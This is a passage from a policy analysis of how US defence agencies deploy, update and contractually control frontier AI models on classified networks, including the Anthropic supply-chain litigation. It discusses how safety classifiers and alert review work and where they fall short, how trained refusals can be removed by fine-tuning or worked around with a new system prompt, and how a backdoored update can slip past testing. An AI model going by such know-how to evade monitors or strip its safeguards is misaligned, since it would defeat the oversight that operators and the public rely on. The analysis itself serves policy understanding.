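Hegseth also tried to speed up approvals. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he wanted officials to more quickly accept one another's authorizations to operate. These measures address the testing and approval steps, which are more likely than the transfer to slow a replacement.

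There is little public evidence of compliance, and most of it concerns unclassified systems. GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's classified clouds six days after the memorandum, five days past the 30-day mark. Microsoft must have started work on it before Hegseth signed. On GenAI.mil the department clearly missed the target. ChatGPT opened there on 31 August with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 was promised "soon", a source told Vincent. By then GPT-5.6 had been public for 53 days, and GPT-5.4 for more than 130, since it came out before GPT-5.5.

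OpenAI was faster elsewhere in government. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was available by 4 August, 26 days after its broad release, in the edition of ChatGPT Enterprise authorized under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. An unclassified service that already has its authorization can therefore get a new model within 30 days. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil was a new installation in a separate environment, which helps explain its delay, but its users still got an older model, GPT-5.4.

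In the spring, the department was still "looking to" extend GenAI.mil to classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 with additional models, according to Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Chief Digital and AI Office, quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

In June, five months after Hegseth's memorandum, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement to close "the capability gap" between the public and national security staff. It set no new target for how many days deployment may trail public release. The best evidence on whether the 30-day target is being met would be the deployment speed figures that Hegseth ordered for GenAI.mil and six other priority projects, but those go to two senior officials each month.

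### When the government gets a model first

The government can also receive a model before the public does, which makes the release lag negative. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary process for this that applies to any "covered frontier model". A model is covered if its ability to carry out cyberattacks or defend against them passes a classified threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

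The order allows the government to have a model up to 30 days before trusted partners do, though news reports often described this as 30 days before public release. If the partners have the model for three weeks before everyone else, the government can have it up to 51 days before the public.

Fortune (2026) reported that companies agreed to a framework in August but that the administration didn't plan to publish it. The public therefore can't see which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Tom's Hardware reported that every major US developer had agreed by May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments.

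GPT-5.6 went through a version of this process before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was restricting the model's release at the administration's request (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). At first, only government-approved entities could use it. The Commerce Department's centre tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The broad release came on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), giving approved users a 13-day head start. Yet 53 days after the broad release, GenAI.mil was still offering the Pentagon's ordinary users GPT-5.4, even though another part of the government had received early access to GPT-5.6.

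Anthropic's Mythos is a stronger example of a reversed lag. Anthropic had tightly restricted access to the model because of its hacking abilities, but US agencies used it to look for weaknesses in their own classified systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a US official later told the news agency about the testing. These reports don't establish that anyone also installed Mythos on a classified network for analysts.

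Early access can also end suddenly. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA lost access to the model in June, during the government's dispute with Anthropic. An agency that had built its work around a preview would have had to go back to an older model.

For most classified users, the main benefit of a preview would be starting preparation, transfer, testing and approval earlier. If these steps take 65 days in total, starting them 30 days before public release would cut the release lag from 65 days to 35. This works only if the developer hands over the weights or at least lets the agency test the model, and if the weights don't change much before release. The executive order provides for "access" but doesn't specify what kind.

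*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that assessments before deployment can't by themselves establish how useful a model is in a particular operation. Developers admit that many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for the real task, and that the results depend on the tools around the model. An agency would still have to try the new version on its own work.

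### What a gap of some months costs

An older model's weaker capabilities are usually a bigger problem than its outdated knowledge, because a document library can supply recent facts. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said the model could carry out multi-step work with less help than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 added a mode that works harder on a task and delegates parts of it. A user with GPT-5.4 has to do more of the planning and checking.

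Suppose the length of task that the best model can finish doubles every four months and now stands at eight hours of a skilled person's work. A model 95 days behind could finish tasks of about 4.7 hours, and one 187 days behind could finish tasks of about 2.8 hours. A user would barely notice the difference when summarizing a two-page report, but might have to break the rewrite of a large program into pieces and put them together by hand.

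The lag probably does the most harm in cybersecurity, because attackers can use newer models. If Mythos could find weaknesses in classified systems within hours, a defender using a model six months older might miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model could find. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote in June that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were arguing against restricting Mythos, but their point also strengthens the case for updating defenders' tools, because it means attackers have alternatives.

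Government tools are worse than public ones partly because their models are older and partly because they lack features. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to use the model inside an email inbox or to build agents (programs in which the model carries out a series of steps). This is one person's estimate, and it concerns GenAI.mil, which is unclassified.

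### When an older version is the better choice

An agency that has used a version for six months knows a good deal about its faults. Its analysts may have learned that the model translates one dialect badly or tends to drop the caveats from intelligence reports, and they check for those errors. A new version may have fewer faults overall, but the analysts don't yet know what they are.

Changing versions can also make results hard to compare over time. Suppose a team uses a model to score how hostile a foreign government's statements are each week. If the scores jump in the week of an update, the team can't tell whether the government or the model has changed until it runs the old statements through the new version. An investigator who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer also needs the version that gave it.

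Whether to wait for more testing depends on what the model is used for. If a new version would save each of 200 analysts half an hour a day, ten more working days of testing would lose 1,000 hours of their time. If those tests had a 5% chance of catching a serious fault, the delay would be worthwhile only if the fault would take more than 20,000 hours to put right. A fault in a tool that summarizes news articles would almost certainly take less, but one in a tool that helps choose military targets could kill people, and no saving in analysts' time would make up for that.

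Hegseth's memorandum favors speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that a model doesn't behave as its users intend. The presidential memorandum in June also called for the most advanced models "without delay", but it required rigorous testing and ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to draw up standard methods for it. A uniform 30-day deadline suits summarizing news much better than it suits targeting.

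An agency with enough processors can keep the old version for work that depends on it and offer the new one for everything else. Users already prefer different companies' models for different tasks. One defence official told Nextgov/FCW that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for text, and Michael said the models in Maven each had "different attributes depending on the mission".

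## Who can change the model under different contracts and designs

To change a model, an agency needs both access to the right files and the legal right to alter them, and different parties can hold these. For example, a cloud operator may store a model's weights without any right to retrain them, and a developer may own a model it can no longer access.

The power to refuse a change is also split between the developer and the agency. A developer can decline to train a new version, but it usually can't stop people on a classified network from using the old one. The agency can choose not to install a new version, but unless the contract requires the developer to produce a different one, the agency can't make it do so.

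### Five arrangements compared

Companies have published little about who edits system prompts or maintains serving software on classified networks. In the table, "probably" means that the answer follows from how the system works, but no public document confirms it.

| Arrangement | Weights | Serving software | System prompt | Safeguard classifiers | Who can refuse a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
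| Claude Gov, handed to a cloud operator or contractor | Anthropic trained them; others installed them after Pentagon approval | Probably the cloud operator | Probably the integrator or agency | Probably whoever ran the system; the monitor couldn't block anything | Anthropic could decline to train a version; the Pentagon could decline to approve it |
| Microsoft's classified Azure regions | OpenAI trains them; Microsoft installs them | Microsoft | Probably the agency or integrator | Probably Microsoft, with some settings left to customers | OpenAI and Microsoft can decline to supply a version; the agency can decline to use it |
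| Google's air-gapped cloud, run by the customer | Google trains them; the customer probably installs them | The customer, using packages that Google signs | Probably the customer or integrator | Google supplies them; control of the settings depends on the contract | Google can decline to make a version; the customer can leave it uninstalled |
| OpenAI's 2026 Pentagon agreement | OpenAI trains them; the installer is not public | Not public | Not public | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI says it can refuse to weaken its safeguards; the Pentagon's power to refuse an update is not public |
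| Open-weight model that the agency holds | The agency | The agency | The agency | The agency, if it installs any | The agency, within the model's licence |

On Claude Gov, only the model's training could make it refuse a request. Anthropic's usage policy also banned some uses, but the company had no technical means of enforcing it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon could try to get around a trained refusal with a different system prompt. To remove the refusal reliably, the Pentagon needed either new weights from Anthropic or the right and the means to retrain the model.

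In Microsoft's classified regions, an agency picks from the versions Microsoft offers and never handles the weight files. On the commercial Azure service, customers can adjust the content filters but need Microsoft's approval to turn them off. The classified regions may have different rules.

A customer that runs Google's air-gapped cloud decides when to upgrade but can't edit what Google sends, because an altered package would fail the signature check. The customer can also own the machines without having a usable copy of the weights. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which Gemini needs on this product, support confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until a check confirms that the machine is running approved software and then decrypts them only in protected memory. With this feature on, an administrator could run Gemini without ever having a file to retrain.

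The developer of an open-weight model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, publishes the weights for anyone to download. The agency can retrain the model, rewrite its prompt and remove its safeguards without asking anyone, as long as the licence allows it. A fairly small amount of extra training can remove refusals that the developer trained in. But no supplier has to fix serious faults, and the agency's own staff have to notice that a better version exists and bring it in.

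A model's name doesn't reliably indicate who controls its safeguards. Microsoft runs the service that offers GPT-5.2 in its classified clouds, while OpenAI says it runs the safeguards itself under its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached that agreement on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI wrote that it protects these red lines by retaining "full discretion over our safety stack", the classifiers and other safeguards around the model.

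The deployment is cloud-only, so OpenAI does not put its models on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI also promised not to supply models without safety training, and said the design would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, "including running and updating classifiers". Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the government.

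OpenAI quoted the contract's wording on permitted uses but described the safety stack only in its own words. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI may install a new classifier over the Pentagon's objection, or whether the Pentagon may order one switched off during an operation. The account also omits how updates would reach an isolated network.

In an update on 2 March, OpenAI said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services under this agreement and would need a new one. A new agreement could set different safeguards and have someone else run them.

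### What running a classifier on an isolated network involves

A classified prompt can't leave the network for a safety check, so the safety classifier has to run inside the network. It needs its own share of the processors and has to sit between the user and the model to check every request. Its operator must decide whether it blocks suspicious requests or only records them. Blocking can stop legitimate work in the middle of an operation. Recording avoids that but reveals misuse only after it has happened.

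People then have to review the alerts, and they need clearance and permission to see the work. Suppose users send a million prompts a day, of which 20 break the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else produces 18 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 85 hours a day, or about 11 full-time reviewers. Raising the alert threshold might cut the false alerts to 100 and the real ones to 12. One or two people could then review them all, but the system would miss eight violations a day instead of two.

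A cleared engineer could change that score in minutes, if the Pentagon's rules for changing the system allow it. New classifier weights take longer because they must be packaged, transferred and tested.

Finding suitable training examples is harder. OpenAI can collect examples of misuse on its public service, but ordinary traffic on a military network looks very different. Analysts there routinely and legitimately write about killings, weapons and intercepted calls, so a classifier trained on public conversations may raise far too many false alarms. Training on the network's own prompts would help but would have to take place on the high side. The government might also treat the resulting weights as classified, which would prevent OpenAI's uncleared staff from inspecting the classifier.

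### Is it "safety theater"?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo of 27 February, according to the court's account of the news report. He had an obvious interest in criticizing OpenAI, because Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's business to it that day, but a good technical argument supports the criticism.

A classifier has access to the text of a request but often not to its purpose. If an analyst asks a model to find patterns in a list of phone calls, the text may not show whether the callers are Americans or how the government got the records. Likewise, a model that labels vehicles in an aerial image can't determine whether a person will review the result before anyone fires. To detect violations of two of OpenAI's red lines, the classifier would need facts that may not be in the prompt.

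OpenAI answers that no single safeguard has to do everything. Cleared staff could know context that a classifier lacks, and the contract and existing law restrict the same uses. The company also argues that its cloud-only design rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. This argument is convincing for a drone that must keep working after it loses its data link. But a weapon with a working link could get its instructions from a model in a data centre, so the design makes this use harder but not impossible.

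If OpenAI runs the layer as described, "safety theater" is too harsh a label. A classifier that can block requests would stop some blatant misuse and force other users to disguise what they are doing. Claude Gov had nothing comparable. But OpenAI has only said what its design "will enable", and it has published no evidence of how the layer performs on a classified network.

The layer is also in tension with the government's case against Anthropic. Emil Michael justified the supply chain designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. A company that runs and updates a blocking classifier at its own discretion would have more power to interfere than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

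### "Any lawful use"

In his January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Under this provision, the supplier can't forbid a use that the law permits.

The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for such a term in autumn 2025, while discussing a deployment on GenAI.mil. By then, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. As of January 2026, it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

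The Pentagon mainly argues that a vendor should not be able to overrule the military. Michael declared that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. A commander in the middle of an attack can't sensibly wait for a company to answer the phone. At a February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

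Anthropic replied that the law lags behind the technology. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The company also argued that it knew how its models fail and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could discover the reliability problem in its own tests, but testing can't settle the surveillance question because a model could carry out lawful mass surveillance very well.

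OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and added restrictions, but some of these depend on the government's own rules. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That clause prohibits nothing if none of them requires human control. OpenAI says the contract ties the government to today's standards even if those standards change later. The quoted text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but not for "Department policy" in general, so the parties could disagree about which policy applies.

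A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them under a contract that allows any lawful use. To change that, the government needs a separate promise from the supplier. The technology news site The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon allows any lawful government purpose and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The contract isn't public, so it's unclear whether Google could refuse a particular adjustment. Filters are also separate from the model's weights, so a duty to adjust them doesn't necessarily require Google to retrain Gemini.

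A developer that objects may not be free to stop work. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that contracts under the standard federal procurement regulations require the contractor to keep performing while a dispute is pending. Stopping could put the company in breach and damage the performance record that officials consult before awarding new contracts. The Pentagon also buys technology through agreements outside those regulations, in which the parties negotiate such duties themselves.

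Google faced this problem with its original contract for Project Maven, under which it built software to recognize objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract. Google kept working and later chose not to seek follow-on contracts. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel, although the contract isn't public. For a developer in that position, the practical way to refuse is to let the contract run out.

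### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole government, spent much of 2026 writing a standard contract clause for AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". It also prohibited a system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but stated that the supplier did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier might therefore have had to switch off a classifier or rewrite a system prompt, but it could have left refusals trained into the model in place.

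After industry objected, GSA published a second draft in June. The new draft limited the licence to the purposes of each contract and to commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It let the supplier keep ownership of the underlying model and did not require the supplier to disclose the model's weights.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. Where it applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government can run its own automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

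The final clause also gives the government some warning of changes:

- The contractor must report a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers less accurate within seven days of identifying it.
- Before replacing or discontinuing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer its successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
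- If another company controls the retirement, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may come after the change has taken effect. An air gap helps because a worse version can't reach users until someone installs it, and an agency that gets the notice before then can keep the old version. But the duty to notify concerns changes, so it doesn't clearly cover a contractor that discovers an old fault in a version already on the network.

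The 30-day comparison is harder to arrange behind an air gap. To test both versions on classified prompts, the agency needs both on the classified network and enough processors to run them. If the contractor offers the successor only on an unclassified service, the agency has to test it with invented examples. Because the clause requires only "reasonable efforts", a contractor could argue that a second installation on a classified network goes beyond that.

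The rule on models retired by another company matters for integrators such as Palantir, which don't control how long the models they build on stay available. An agency that buys through an integrator can hold the integrator to the notice period but can't make it keep a model that the developer has withdrawn.

Many classified deployments probably fall outside the clause. GSA intended it for its own government-wide contracts, as Alston & Bird noted of the June draft, so it doesn't automatically apply to agreements the Pentagon negotiates directly with developers. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts, but Will reports that they don't have to.

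Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the June draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC, a trade association of government contractors, said the duties that the draft would have passed on to open-weight developers were unworkable (PSC, 2026). A developer that posts its weights online may have no contract with the integrator that downloads them, in which case the integrator cannot impose duties on it.

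The final clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Contractors also don't have to pass down its foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose developers publish their training data and code as well as their weights. The exception doesn't cover models with only public weights, which makes some sense because outsiders can't inspect how those models were trained.

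### May an agency retrain a model without its developer?

According to Trope, the Pentagon wants the right to modify and upgrade its AI systems with or without the original contractor. It published guidance on acquiring such rights in August 2025. Similar concerns arose earlier over other military equipment. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Army and Air Force lacked the technical data rights they needed to maintain some of their equipment, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, which limited their freedom to change their maintenance plans.

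The Pentagon usually seeks rights to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train people to use it. Trope notes that these rights don't usually extend to upgrades. The line between a repair and an upgrade is less clear for a language model than for an aircraft, because further training can both fix a model's faults and add new abilities. If a contract allows "maintenance" without mentioning training the model, each side could make a reasonable case about whether such training is allowed.

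Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. An agency needs either the weights or a service that trains the model on its behalf, but it doesn't need the developer's original training data. A secret-level agency could fine-tune a model to follow its report format using a few thousand of its own reports. If the supplier keeps the weights, as the June draft of GSA's clause allowed, the agency can fine-tune the model only through a training service the supplier chooses to offer.

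A fine-tuned model can have two owners. Under GSA's first draft, the government would have owned the fine-tuned version while the supplier kept the base model. If the fine-tuning produced an adapter, the government would have owned a small file that works only with the supplier's weights. The government's licence to use those weights would have ended with the contract, making the adapter useless unless the agency negotiated a longer licence.

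Zava explains that the final clause requires the contractor to delete government data and custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights", when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that wants to keep its fine-tuned version must say so in writing before the contractor deletes it, and still needs a licence for the base model.

Fine-tuning can also make it harder to keep a network's model up to date. An adapter trained for one version generally won't work properly with the next, because the weights have changed, so the agency has to repeat the training and testing for each new version. If this takes four weeks after the new model arrives, a 35-day release lag becomes a 63-day wait for users of the fine-tuned version. Open-weight models have the same delay, even though the agency needs nobody's permission to retrain them.

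## What the Anthropic cases showed about control after delivery

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon produced sworn evidence about what a developer can still do to a model after it reaches a classified network, a subject companies rarely discuss in public. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Much of the litigation concerned free speech and fair procedure, but both courts also had to consider how updates work, because the government's original case relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation.

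### The kill-switch claim

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a memorandum dated 2 March that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

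Disabling Claude in the middle of an operation would require a live connection to it, or help from someone with access to the machines. Drift of the kind Michael described would require new weights, because a static model doesn't learn from new data. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, needs no access after delivery because the developer can train it into the weights beforehand.

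The government's record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could do any of this. Pentagon rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth had announced the designation three days earlier.

According to the district court's summary, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in a sworn declaration that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model on a national security system, and that a new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. In the appeals court, Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

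Ramasamy works for Anthropic, and when a court calls a fact undisputed, it means only that the other side didn't contest it. But this evidence deserves more weight than most testimony from an interested party, because the Pentagon controls access to its own networks and was well placed to find a remote connection if there was one. It had begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers never claimed that the audit had found any.

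Ramasamy's declaration covers only Anthropic's own access. A cloud operator can stop a model that runs on its machines, so a kill switch of a sort exists outside Anthropic's control.

### From the kill switch to the next update

The government soon changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In later filings, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's [the Department of War's] true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

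On 8 April, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard the second case, refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Its order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also told the parties to address whether Anthropic could "affect the functioning of its artificial-intelligence models before or after" delivery, and by what means. The question covered updates as well as the original models. The judges had already noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates and that Claude had built-in safeguards against uses the company considers harmful.

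The update theory fits the Pentagon's conduct better than the kill-switch theory. Hegseth's February announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. An official who expected the company to sabotage Claude during an operation would have had strong reason to remove it sooner, although a sudden removal could also have disrupted operations. If the danger lay in the next version, the Pentagon could safely keep using the installed one while it looked for a replacement.

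But the update theory also weakens the government's case for acting urgently. The Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so it could have refused all new versions while it heard Anthropic's side.

### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August, the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic lacks access to deployed models, and it set aside the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress wrote section 3252 out of concern that a globalized technology industry had exposed military networks to attack. The court read it as covering covert acts and hacks by an adversary, so a supplier's open insistence on contract terms did not qualify.

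The court rejected the argument about poisoned updates for two reasons. The Pentagon controls when it installs future models, so concern about them didn't justify skipping advance notice to Anthropic. The risk also wasn't specific to Anthropic, since many military software suppliers could try to slip something unwanted into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, and the court held that asking questions and bargaining stubbornly don't make a supplier a potential saboteur.

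The judge also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the government was discussing with Anthropic how to use its new model, Mythos, in sensitive settings. Those discussions are good evidence that officials did not fear every model Anthropic trains. They are weaker evidence that officials did not fear sabotage in combat, since an official could reasonably trust a model to look for software flaws but not to help choose targets.

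The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The designation rested on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal technology purchases. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under that law. It noted that Anthropic admits to encoding restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

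The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, so the judges did not need to find that a kill switch existed. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon could keep an installed version for as long as it liked, but it would eventually need a newer one, and Anthropic would decide what went into it.

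The majority's examples of past trouble are less convincing than the argument about future versions, which would hold without them. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the only ones the district court discussed in detail, involved the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. The majority also cited a dispute over an overseas military operation, after which the Pentagon was unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Press reports in the case record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role, but the district court found no sign that the company had tried to stop its use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

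Both rulings can stand because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
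| Purpose or effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
| Ruling | District court set the designation aside, 27 August | D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, 25 September |

The narrower law covers an adversary subverting a system, and a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain requests is hard to describe that way. The broader law covers "any person" manipulating a product, which describes such a company more easily. Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the district court's conclusions under the narrower law. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review actions under the broader one. The Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Anthropic out of its contracts. The district court accepted that, even without a designation,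 the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier through ordinary purchasing rules.

### Henderson's dissent and the rehearing request

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the oral argument in May, according to Whitford (2026), a reporter for the legal news service MLex. In her written dissent, Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it in the law, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so requires an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. In her view, the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that she argued Anthropic did fit the definition, but this appears to be an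 error.

The judges disagreed about whether openly training a model to behave in a certain way counts as manipulating it. The majority wrote that the answer "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The problem is that this reading could apply to every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and decide what goes into the next version. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

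Before excluding a supplier, the law requires the secretary to determine that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining each possible use of Claude by each main contractor. If the secretary can reject narrower measures because studying them would take time and money, the second requirement won't restrain him much.

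On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

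The rehearing request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could change what counts as manipulation under section 4713, but the Pentagon would still need new model versions.

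### Dependence on the next version

A developer with no access to a classified network can still affect what its customer gets. The table compares the kill switch Michael described with three things a developer could do without one.

| What the developer does | Does it need access to the installed model? | When does it take effect? | Would testing before deployment catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down or alters the installed version | Yes, and Anthropic has none | At once | No, because it happens after the tests |
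| Openly trains a new restriction into the next version | No | When the Pentagon installs that version | Almost certainly |
| Hides a backdoor in a version before delivery | No | When the triggering input appears | Often not |
| Stops supplying new versions | No | Gradually, over months | There is nothing to test |

The second row is probably closest to what worried the majority. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, but it could have tried to train the next Claude Gov to refuse such work. The Pentagon would then have had to choose between a newer model that refused some tasks and an older one that was less capable.

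The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. The institute is right about this, because a military that has built its work around one company's model is worse off if the next version is unsuitable or never comes, whatever the company's motives.

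How much power this gives the developer depends on how quickly the customer can switch. Suppose again that the length of task the best model can finish doubles every four months. If a developer stops supplying new versions, its last version falls behind the best model by a factor of two after four months and a factor of eight after a year. The Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude in the 195 days after President Trump's order of 27 February. At the assumed rate, a model frozen on the day of the order would have fallen behind by a factor of about three over those 195 days.

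That would be a serious loss, but it would build up slowly enough for the Pentagon to bring in another supplier. A working kill switch would leave no time for that. A credible threat of a shutdown in combat could therefore justify removing a model immediately, while dependence on future versions is a reason to keep a second supplier ready, or to hold an open-weight model that the Pentagon's own staff can retrain.

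Excluding Anthropic doesn't end this dependence. OpenAI, Google and xAI also decide what goes into their next models, and the Pentagon can't quickly train a comparable replacement for any of them. The main difference is that OpenAI accepted an "all lawful purposes" term. That term obliges the supplier to permit a use, but it doesn't guarantee that the next model will be good at it.

### Can testing catch a sabotaged version?

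Testing before deployment works well against restrictions that a developer adds openly. If a new version refused to help choose targets, testers who gave it targeting tasks would soon notice. The Pentagon could then reject that version but would still lack a better one.

Concealed changes are harder to find. If a fault affects a share p of all prompts and testers try n prompts at random, their chance of missing it is:

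chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)^n

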